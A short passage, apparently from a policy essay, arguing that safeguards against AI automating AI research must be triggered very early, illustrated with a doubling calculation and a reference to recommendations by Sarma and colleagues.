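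A trigger for AI may also have to come very early. Suppose the share of AI research that AI automates doubles every six months, and a safeguard takes two years to build and must be ready when the share reaches 50 per cent. Work would have to start when the share is about 3 per cent, which officials could easily mistake for noise. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and they suggest starting now with those that governments can finish quickly.
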